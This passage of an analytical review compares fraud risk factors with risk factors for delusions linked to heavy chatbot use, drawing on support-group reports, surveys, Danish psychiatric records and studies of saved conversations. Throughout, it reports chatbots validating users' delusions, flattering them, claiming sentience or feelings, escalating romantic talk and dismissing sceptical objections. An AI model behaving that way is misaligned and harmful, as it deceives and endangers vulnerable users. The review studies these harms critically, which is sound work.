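| Trust | A scripted character becomes part of the target's day | Useful and agreeable answers build trust without a script |
| Early reward | A quick profit on a fake investment site | Praise, and details that seem to confirm the idea |
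| Isolation | The scammer asks for secrecy | The user hides the idea or prefers the chatbot's company |
| End | A large payment and a frozen account | No planned end |

In both cases, the early reward makes the person more willing to go further. But nobody steers a conversation with an ordinary chatbot towards the next stage, so the process can stop whenever the chatbot disagrees, the user gets bored or a friend objects. This presumably happens in most conversations. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, though, a user brought the chatbot sceptical articles and objections from acquaintances, and the chatbot dismissed them.

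### The 185 reports

The Human Line Project is a support group in Montreal for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded what it described, but they could not examine anyone or check the facts. The group's chief executive is a co-author, although researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis.

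The median age was 35, and the middle half of the group were between 27 and 45. Of the 80 people whose accounts gave a gender, 55 were men and 25 were women. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity.

The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts (55 percent). This was hard to judge from a short account, and the two raters initially agreed in only 71 percent of cases. Among the 102 people, 58 had grandiose beliefs and 35 believed that others were persecuting them. The most common theme, found in 47 people, was that an AI was conscious. Only 16 thought they had made a scientific discovery, so Allan Brooks, one of the best-known cases, is not typical.

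In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 3 of the 185 accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging the beliefs. Validation may well have been more common than the accounts show, because the raters could count only what people mentioned, and a wife who describes her husband's breakdown may never have read his chats. But people who contact a group for victims of chatbots already blame the chatbot and may remember its agreement better than its warnings.

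Social isolation was the most common outcome, appearing in 57 percent of accounts. It appeared in 84 percent of the accounts from relatives and others, but in 31 percent of those from the affected people. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, which probably explains part of the gap. People who have withdrawn may also not think of themselves as withdrawn.

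These accounts describe isolation that followed heavy chatbot use, so they don't show that the people were lonely beforehand. Their reasons for using a chatbot only hint at whether they were. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 30 wanted companionship, but 32 used it for creative work or leisure, and 24 for work or education (people could have several reasons).

A fraud survey would find little of this harm, because only 17 of the 185 accounts mentioned losing money. Losing a job came up in 31, a hospital admission in 39 and the breakdown of a relationship in 61. Four relatives or friends described a suicide.

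### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

The accounts for 86 of the 185 people included when the harm began, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic. That month, ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations.

People can't have become much more prone to delusions within a few months. If the increase was real, either more people were using chatbots intensively or the chatbots had changed. That update lasted only days, so it can't by itself explain cases that began in August. The new memory feature lasted longer and would strengthen the process Dohnány and colleagues describe, because a belief from one conversation could carry over into the next.

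But the timing of the survey could have produced much of this pattern. The form went online in August 2025, when recent events were easiest to remember, and someone harmed in 2023 might no longer have been looking for a support group. Among the accounts that gave a duration, the median was four months, so someone whose delusion began in December 2025 might still have believed it when collection ended on 2 February 2026 and seen nothing to report. Both effects would make mid-2025 look worse than the months before and after it.

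Simulations provide better evidence that the model matters. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 invented people, based on 40 published cases, in conversations with six chatbots. There were two versions of each person. Both became more distressed as the conversation went on, but only one also had a delusion, for example that the AI was a god.

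Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 at least partly confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller models in 53 to 61 percent. The study tested every chatbot with the same invented people, so the difference must come from the chatbots. A user with the same delusion could therefore get agreement more than ten times as often from one chatbot as from another. However, the study did not include GPT-4o, and it measured what the chatbots wrote rather than its effect on readers.

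Which model people used may explain when they were harmed better than it explains who was harmed. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT in 2025, and very few of them are known to have become delusional. To separate the model's effect from differences between users, researchers would need to know how many people used each model each month and for how long. The support group's accounts can't provide those figures because they cover only reported cases of harm, just as fraud complaints leave out people who hung up on the scammer.

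### Young adults at risk of psychosis

A survey can include people who use chatbots heavily and come to no harm. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses. All respondents completed a questionnaire about possible early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing they were. A high score means a clinician should look more closely, but it isn't a diagnosis.

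People with high scores were about as likely as others to have tried AI (241 of 267, or 90 percent, compared with 605 of 685, or 88 percent), but they used it differently.

| Among people who had used AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Started six or more conversations on a typical day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
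| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |

(The difference in session length could be due to chance, although the abstract lists it among the findings.)

People at elevated risk of psychosis used chatbots more often, which fraud research would call greater exposure. Of the 113 people who used a chatbot several times a day, 53 (47 percent) were at elevated risk, compared with 26 percent of less frequent users. Even if each conversation were equally risky for everyone, people at elevated risk would be over-represented among those harmed. If they are also more susceptible in each conversation, the two effects would multiply.

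The survey can't show whether early symptoms lead people to chatbots, frequent use makes symptoms worse, or loneliness contributes to both. Some of the overlap also comes from the questions. Someone who suspects other people of wanting to harm them will tend to score high on the psychosis questionnaire and also agree that AI is helping those people. People can agree with other statements without being delusional. In the low-risk group, 11 percent agreed that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, which a sensible person might believe after reading about online advertising.

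### Danish psychiatric records

Medical records can reveal cases that nobody has volunteered to a researcher. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of almost 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Others had become suicidal, harmed themselves, or used a chatbot in ways that made an eating disorder worse, such as counting calories.

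Neither 38 out of 54,000 nor 38 out of 126 is a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. A case could turn up only if the patient mentioned one and somebody wrote it down. Some patients probably benefited, since the notes of 32 described uses that seemed helpful for their mental health, including company and information about their illness.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, argues in the statement from Aarhus University that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The records make this plausible, particularly for delusions, but they can't show how much greater the risk is for these people than for others, because everyone in them was already a psychiatric patient.

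The 38 patients had a median age of 28, seven years younger than the people in the support group's accounts. But the median for all patients in the Danish service was 27. The typical age in reported cases may therefore depend mostly on where researchers find them, just as fraud victims seem older in some sources than in others.

### What the conversations contain

Saved conversations are the best record of what a chatbot wrote because they don't depend on memory. Moore and colleagues obtained conversations from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in total. They used a language model to check each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's judgements matched the researchers' own 78 percent of the time. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so a few of these people may also appear in the 185 reports.

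Every log contained expressions of friendship between user and chatbot, and in every log the user treated the chatbot as sentient. In all but one, the chatbot also wrote as if it were sentient or had emotions, and it did so in 21 percent of all chatbot messages. In 37.5 percent, it told users that they or their ideas had great significance. (Moore and colleagues report romantic interest among all 19 users in one passage and among 15 in another.)

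That attachment appeared in every log sounds like strong evidence, but most of the logs were enormous. Suppose that an ordinary, healthy user writes one affectionate message in every thousand. The chance of finding at least one would be

in a log of 20,600 messages, the average: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 100 percent

in the shortest log, of 125 messages: 1 − 0.999¹²⁵ ≈ 12 percent

We would therefore expect most of the logs to contain some affection, whether or not it had anything to do with a delusion. The five logs with fewer than 1,500 messages are more informative, although a few mistakes by the language model could produce the same result. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had none from comparable users who were not delusional.

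After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This fits the idea that a chatbot picks up what the user says and adds to it. The conversations often started harmlessly. One person was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character played by the chatbot, and another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters.

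The logs contain much less information about the people. Only four of the 19 gave any personal details, and the researchers had no medical records. Of the messages for which the model was known, 81 percent came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the study can't show whether the same people would have fared better with another chatbot.

A much larger study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which develops Claude. The system found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1,140 conversations (0.076 percent). This category includes replies with invented information as well as replies that confirm a delusion. In about 720 conversations (0.048 percent), the system found signs that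 the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The second figure is probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to explain what they did next.

Both percentages are shares of conversations. The 1,140 conversations could come from almost as many people or from far fewer who returned to the same subject every day. Brooks alone could have added dozens in a week. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how many Claude users have a delusion.

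The content of these conversations also supports the proposed mechanism. Chatbots distorted reality most often by agreeing with users, and less often by making things up. Users typically looked for confirmation and built on it. In most of the groups of similar conversations that the researchers examined, the problem grew as the conversation continued. But the false beliefs were often ordinary, and most commonly concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether a former partner was a narcissist.

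Sharma and colleagues also rated each user's vulnerability, which could mean a mental health crisis, a major upheaval or isolation. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which comes to 5,000 of the 1.5 million. That is more than four times the number with severe potential for distortion. Even if every one of those 1,140 conversations had involved a severely vulnerable person,

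1,140 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 23 percent

of the conversations with severely vulnerable people would have had that potential, and 77 percent would not. Being in crisis is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to whether a particular conversation will go badly.

When a conversation had at least a moderate potential to mislead or disempower the user, signs that this had happened were most closely associated with two other features, treating the chatbot as an authority and being emotionally attached to it. These results combine distorted beliefs with other problems, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and later regretting it. They fit a study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, in which people's answers to general-knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while believing it was conscious mattered less.

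The link with authority may be partly circular, though. The same kind of system rated both the user's attitude and the harm, based on a single conversation. Someone who already believes that Claude is a divine being will count as treating it as an authority and probably as holding a distorted belief. Researchers would have to follow the same users across conversations to find out whether deference comes before the distorted belief.

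### The dispute over earlier mental illness

The Human Line Project has said that most of its members had no history of mental illness. If that is right, chatbots may be able to make healthy people delusional. But the accounts collected through the project's own website don't clearly support this. Morrin and colleagues found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32 percent of the 185 accounts, but that figure is too low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 (55 percent) reported a diagnosis.

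The two statements may not conflict. The people who filled in the form are a different group from the members, and a diagnosis can mean anything from mild anxiety to schizophrenia. Only 8 of the 95 reported a psychotic disorder. Perhaps most of the people affected had no history of psychosis and more than half had some other condition.

Even if most cases had no history at all, earlier illness could still be a strong risk factor. Imagine a million chatbot users, of whom 100,000 have had a mental illness, and suppose that the illness makes a delusion four times as likely:

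with a history: 100,000 × 20 per 100,000 = 20 cases

without a history: 900,000 × 5 per 100,000 = 45 cases

In this invented example, 69 percent of the cases have no history of mental illness because most users have none. The support group's statement is therefore not evidence that such a history makes little difference.

Clinicians also object that a person without a diagnosis may still have been at risk because of mild, untreated symptoms, weeks of poor sleep or drug use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose drug history mattered a great deal. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several influences rather than the primary cause. It had agreed with the patient's delusions and may have made treatment harder. If the patient had reported the case through a website form and left out the drugs, the chatbot would have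 looked like the only cause.

Sleep loss, mentioned in 29 of the 185 accounts, is harder to interpret. It can be an early sign of mania, help bring on psychosis, or result from talking to a chatbot until morning. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists poor sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the harms of chatbots, and adds that they may come before a more serious breakdown. An account written months later will rarely show whether the sleepless nights or the strange ideas came first.

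The ages of the people affected might suggest that something new is happening. Schizophrenia and related illnesses usually begin between the late teens and the mid-twenties. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) note that people in many of the reported cases are older than that, and that some have no recorded severe mental illness. They suggest that older people may find it more unsettling to change their minds about whether a machine can be a person, because they grew up with a firmer distinction between the two. But this is only a hypothesis, and people who join a support group or fill in its form may be older for other reasons. For example, a 20-year-old in a first psychotic episode may go straight to a psychiatric service, and the family, told that it is schizophrenia, may never contact a group about chatbots.

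In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that the cases should be grouped together. The popular label "AI psychosis" covers both people whose existing illness worsened and people whom a chatbot supposedly made ill. They point out that persecutory, grandiose and romantic delusions are all familiar from older disorders, and only the subject matter is new. A man who once would have heard messages from the radio may now find them in ChatGPT. The chatbot might have changed only what his delusion was about, while in another case it might have turned a passing idea into a firm belief.

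We can't tell from volunteered stories how often each of these happens. Families may be more likely to report someone who had always seemed well, since a chatbot is then the most obvious explanation. People with a diagnosis may be better at recognising their own symptoms, and so more likely to write about themselves. We don't know which bias is larger. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

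The volunteered cases show that people have become delusional while using chatbots heavily, and the saved logs show that the chatbots often agreed with them. To find out who is at risk, researchers would need to compare these people with others who used the same chatbot just as much but stayed well. They would also need to have asked both groups, before any delusions began, about sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms.

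## Whether fraud risk factors predict chatbot harm

If the fraud findings carry over to chatbots, low wariness and cognitive decline should raise the risk of harm, but age by itself should not. The table compares the evidence on these and other factors. A match means the fraud and chatbot findings point the same way. Every match is weak, because none of the chatbot studies measured a trait first and then recorded who was later harmed.

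| Factor | Fraud finding | Chatbot finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No consistent rise in risk with age | Half of reported cases aged 27 to 45 | Weak match |
| Cognitive decline | Slightly more susceptible | None | Untested |
| Loneliness | Small effect when measured before the fraud | Many who report their own harm wanted company | Weak match |
| Financial stress | More losses to promises, fewer responses to threats | None | Untested |
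| Low wariness | Best-supported trait | Deferring to the chatbot goes with signs of harm | Weak match |
| Impulsivity | Higher among young victims, by their own account | None | Untested |
| Recent crisis | More bad events among victims, but hardly any effect when recorded first | Riskier conversations when users seem vulnerable | Weak match |
| Proneness to psychosis | Not measured | More frequent use and more delusion-like experiences | Nothing to compare |
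| Hours of use | Not measured | Very heavy use in 23 percent of reports | Nothing to compare |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | Not measured | Theme of 46 percent of reported delusions | Nothing to compare |

Low wariness is the risk factor with the most support in fraud research, but nobody has measured it directly in chatbot users. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found a link between treating the chatbot as an authority and signs of harm, though that link may be partly circular.

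In the same study, the more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had at least a moderate potential to mislead or disempower them. A similar link between bad events and fraud almost disappeared when Sur and colleagues recorded the events first. The link between vulnerability and chatbot harm could shrink in the same way, because the harm can itself make a user seem vulnerable. For example, someone whose marriage is collapsing because of a theory they built with a chatbot will look like a person in crisis.

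For loneliness, the result depends on who filed the report. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 American adults, allows a rough comparison with the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed:

people reporting their own harm: 30 of 95 ≈ 32 percent wanted company

accounts from relatives, partners and others: 7 of 90 ≈ 8 percent

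American chatbot users: about 9 percent use one for companionship

People who want company are more than three times as common among cases as among users if we go by the first group, but no more common if we go by the second. Relatives may not know why someone started using a chatbot, but people who looked for company may also be more willing to write to a support group. Wanting company is also not quite the same as being lonely.

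Nobody has tested whether financial stress makes chatbot users more susceptible, but it probably makes people less likely to use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41 percent of lower-income adults use them, compared with 66 percent of upper-income adults. If the same share of all adults in each group were harmed, the risk per user would be about 1.6 times as high in the lower-income group (66 ÷ 41).

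The fraud and chatbot findings come closest to differing on conscientiousness, which is related to impulse control. Fraud victims scored slightly lower on it in two studies, but in experiments it did not reliably change the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. The experiments could easily have missed a difference that small.

### Factors that fraud research did not measure

Proneness to psychosis may matter more for chatbot harm than any fraud risk factor. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical centre, in which chatbot use coincided with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of these cases, 61 percent involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This is evidence of higher risk only if first-episode patients made up a much smaller share of all the centre's patients with psychosis.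 The figure may also be high because first-episode patients tend to be young, and so probably use chatbots more than other patients do.

This factor could also distort findings about loneliness. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, young adults with more possible early symptoms of psychosis used AI more for every purpose. The correlation was strongest for emotional support, at 0.33, and was only about 0.15 for automating tasks or learning. Researchers who measured loneliness but not these symptoms might therefore attribute to loneliness a risk that came from the symptoms.

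Hours of chatbot use are the equivalent of exposure to scams, but they vary much more. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts, counting use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted eight hours or more or ran overnight. In the Pew survey, 4 percent of adults, or about 8 percent of chatbot users, said they used chatbots almost constantly. The definitions differ, and the true gap could be larger because many of the accounts may have left out how long the person spent with the chatbot.

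Long hours with a chatbot may harm some people more than others. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in research on social media. Frequent users expressed more conspiracy beliefs, but the link depended on whether they already tended to see events as the work of conspirators. Long chatbot use may also be a result of the harm, since a person in a manic episode may sleep little and type all night.

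It is even harder to tell when people began to believe that the AI was conscious. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 percent of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. The belief appeared in 46 percent of the reported delusions, making it between two and five times as common there as in the general public. But in those accounts, it was often part of the delusion. To treat it as a risk factor, researchers would have to find people who held it before their long conversations began. Finding a chatbot human-like would be a poor warning sign because it is so common. In a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, which Au Yeung and colleagues also cite, 68 percent rated GPT-4o as human-like.

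### Why age is hard to compare

Reported chatbot cases look young beside the popular image of a fraud victim, but younger people also use chatbots more. The Pew survey shows how much more:

| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Use one for emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 13% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% |

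A fairer comparison divides each age group's share of the cases by its share of the users. The survey's totals imply that roughly 20 percent of American adults are under 30, 35 percent are 30 to 49 and 45 percent are 50 or over. For the youngest group, this gives

0.20 × 66 percent ≈ 13 percent of all adults

13 ÷ 49 percent (the share of all adults who use chatbots) ≈ 27 percent of users

The shares of cases are rougher estimates, because Morrin and colleagues published the median and quartile ages rather than a count for each age group. The figures below exclude the 13 people under 18. They are calculated as if the others were spread evenly between the quartiles and a third of the oldest quarter were aged 45 to 49. A ratio above 1 means that a group's share of cases is larger than its share of use.

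| Age | Share of adult cases | Share of users | Cases ÷ users | Cases ÷ daily users | Cases ÷ users seeking emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 27% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–49 | 53% | 43% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 and over | 18% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

People aged 50 and over are under-represented among the cases compared with all users, but over-represented compared with people who use chatbots for emotional support. In the second comparison, the youngest adults are under-represented. We don't know which comparison is right because we don't know which kind of use leads to harm. If harm comes mainly from long emotional conversations, an older person who has them may be at greater risk than a younger one, but if it comes from any kind of daily use, the older person may be at less risk.

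Even daily use is a crude measure, since it covers both a user who asks for one recipe and a user like Allan Brooks, and the survey did not record hours. If older daily users spent half as long with a chatbot as younger ones, the ratio of their risk to that of younger users would be about 1.5 per hour of use, instead of 0.7 per daily user.

Other problems could change the ratios too. If everyone in the oldest quarter of cases was 50 or over, the first ratio for people aged 50 and over would be 0.9 instead of 0.6. Only 69 percent of the accounts came from North America, while the figures on use are all American. Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over also rose from 12 percent in summer 2024 to 23 percent in February 2026. Most of the dated cases began between those two surveys, when older people made up a smaller share of users. Using the 2024 figures raises the ratio for people aged 50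 and over from 0.6 to about 0.75.

The age of the cases also depends on who volunteers a report. People who wrote about themselves had a median age of 30, while the people whom relatives and others wrote about had a median age of 38. Adults of about 30 or under make up roughly 41 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second. Dividing by the same 27 percent of users gives opposite answers:

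own reports: 41 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.5

reports by others: 24 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.9

Of the 90 accounts by others, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners. Older users who live alone and have no close family have few people who could report on their behalf, so the accounts could miss the isolated older people fraud researchers worry about most.

Age is a weak match because neither the fraud data nor the chatbot data show that old age by itself raises the risk, though the chatbot data can't rule it out.

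### What a risk factor can do as a screen

If researchers found a reliable risk factor, a developer might use it to select users for extra protection. Whether this would work depends heavily on how common harm is among users.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. This is the best-known estimate of how common such serious signs are, and Au Yeung and colleagues still relied on it in August 2026.

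In any population this large, some people would have psychosis or mania in a given week whether or not chatbots existed, so ChatGPT did not necessarily harm the people in this estimate. OpenAI warns that small changes in method could greatly alter the estimate, and that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of healthy users, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.07 percent.

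Still, the estimate can show how well a screen might work. Suppose that 20 percent of users have a risk factor that triples their risk. If *r* is the rate among everyone else, then

0.20 × 3*r* + 0.80 × *r* = 0.07 percent

so *r* is 0.05 percent, and the rate among people with the factor is 0.15 percent. For every million weekly users, this means:

| | Users | Show signs | Show no signs |
|---|---|---|---|
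| With the risk factor | 200,000 | 300 | 199,700 |
| Without it | 800,000 | 400 | 799,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 700 | 999,300 |

The screen would flag 200,000 people, of whom 99.85 percent would show no signs. It would also miss 400 of the 700 people who did show signs (57 percent). These figures assume a factor that triples the risk, which would be stronger than most factors in fraud research.

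Even if a factor multiplied the risk by ten and 20 percent of users still had it, 99.75 percent of the people flagged would show no signs, although the screen would now miss only 29 percent of cases. If a rarer condition, found in 1 percent of users, multiplied the risk by twenty, more than 1 percent of the people flagged would show signs, but the screen would miss 83 percent of cases.

### Protecting selected users or changing the chatbot

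In the first example, a measure that halved the risk for everyone with the factor would prevent 150 of the 700 cases. A change to the chatbot that cut everyone's risk by 21 percent would prevent about as many, without anyone having to identify who has the factor. Even perfect protection for the people with the factor would leave 400 cases.

This favours changing the chatbot for everyone if the change is easy to make and does little harm to other users. Reducing flattery seems to meet both conditions. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. These are counts of replies rather than people, so they don't show how much harm the update prevented.

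Users may not welcome such changes. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential to mislead or disempower them. A company that follows its user ratings could therefore undo the changes, and an optional, less agreeable chatbot might attract mainly people who don't need it.

Expensive measures are harder to justify for every user. A call from a counsellor might help someone in the early stages of psychosis, but flagging 20 percent of 800 million users would produce a list of 160 million people. Human reviewers already struggle with much less. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

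A chatbot can also adapt to the conversation without knowing the user's traits. OpenAI has started to send some sensitive conversations to safer models and to suggest breaks during long sessions. The subject alone can help identify risk. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential to mislead or disempower in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. A chatbot that took more care when discussing relationships and lifestyle would reach many people at risk without asking anyone's age or medical history.

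Traits would be more useful to someone who already knows the person. A psychiatrist treating a first episode of psychosis sees few patients and has good reason to ask each one about chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend including such questions in psychiatric assessments. If a patient turned out not to be at risk, the questions would have taken only a few minutes.

### Does calling people vulnerable blame them?

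Research on risk factors can seem to blame the victim. A company may find it easier to avoid questions about its product if it can say that an injured user was lonely or unstable. People may also keep quiet about what happened for fear of seeming gullible or ill. Au Yeung and colleagues list stigma as one reason to be cautious about making "AI psychosis" a diagnosis.

Fraud research shows that the label "vulnerable" can also help victims. Lazarus, Tickner and McGuire (2025), in *Cybercrime against senior citizens*, draw on the idea of the "ideal victim", whom the public sees as frail, innocent and in no way responsible. Older fraud victims can fit this picture, so calling them vulnerable may bring them sympathy. But it also reinforces a stereotype of older people as gullible, and Lazarus and colleagues think this stereotype makes them attractive to scammers. Someone like Allan Brooks doesn't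 fit the picture, and may get less sympathy because other people seem more deserving.

Stigma would also distort the research. Suppose a trait triples the risk of harm, but people with the trait are a third as likely to report harm because they expect to be judged. Reports would then be equally common among people with and without the trait, and researchers would conclude that the trait made no difference.

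We can't direct help without knowing who needs it. If first-episode patients are at particular risk, hiding this to spare their feelings would leave their doctors and families unprepared. Lazarus and colleagues stress that a risk factor raises the probability of an outcome without determining it. A high rate of harm in a group doesn't show whose fault the harm was, just as a high burglary rate in a street doesn't make the residents responsible. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a recognised name for the problem might also help patients get taken seriously and lead to support groups or hotlines.

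Both sides have a point, because the strength of the objection depends on how the information is used. The objection is strongest against labelling individual users, since nearly everyone flagged in the screening example would be a false positive. It is much weaker against telling clinicians which patients to ask. It doesn't apply to most changes to a chatbot, because making an assistant less flattering, for example, doesn't require telling anyone that they are vulnerable.

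### A study that could settle the question

Morrin and colleagues and Buck and Maheux both call for studies that follow people over time. To find out whether fraud risk factors predict chatbot harm, such a study would also have to record fraud in the same people. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit adults of all ages, including people who hardly use chatbots, and recruit extra participants through memory clinics and psychiatric services.
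2. Before following them, they measure wariness, cognition, loneliness, financial fragility, impulsivity, recent crises and early symptoms of psychosis. They also ask whether participants think AI is conscious.
3. With consent, they log which chatbot each person uses, for how long and for what. They also record scam attempts, for instance through a monthly questionnaire and an occasional simulated scam.
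4. Clinicians who don't know anyone's traits or hours of use interview participants, and where possible a relative, about new false beliefs and other harm. Another team checks reported fraud against bank records.
5. The researchers compare people who came to harm with people who used the same chatbot just as much and stayed well.

The clinicians must not know who has the traits, because they might otherwise interpret an odd remark from a lonely heavy user as a delusion and ignore the same remark from someone else.

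The study would have to be very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a factor that triples the risk in a fifth of the participants, researchers would need about 41 cases. If 0.07 percent of participants became cases, that would require

41 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 58,000 people

To detect a factor that only doubles the risk, researchers would need about 102 cases and 146,000 people. Following participants for a year would probably raise the share who become cases, and recruiting more people at high risk would make the study more efficient. A milder outcome, such as how firmly someone holds a false belief after months of use, would need far fewer participants but might have different causes from a delusion.

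Fraud would be much easier to study in the same group. If 5 percent of the 58,000 participants were defrauded, the researchers would have 2,900 fraud victims to compare with 41 chatbot cases. Existing panels such as the Health and Retirement Study could save years of work because they have already measured many of the traits, but their members are mostly older people. In a panel of 10,000 Americans aged 65 and over, about 700 would use a chatbot daily, and at OpenAI's rate, fewer than one of those 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

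Researchers could also offer a random half of the participants a more sceptical version of their usual chatbot. Nobody would get a more flattering version than they already had, so an ethics board might well approve the study. If lonely people benefited more from the change than others with the same hours of use, that would be good evidence that loneliness makes people more susceptible, and doesn't merely keep them talking for longer.

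To test this directly, the researchers would then build a risk score from the traits that predicted fraud in this group, and pair each person harmed by a chatbot with an unharmed person who had used it just as much. If the harmed person had the higher score in only about half of the pairs, the score would be useless for predicting chatbot harm, whereas 70 percent would mean that some risk factors for fraud also apply to chatbots. The score would also have to predict harm better than one based only on early symptoms of psychosis, because those symptoms might make people easier to defraud too.
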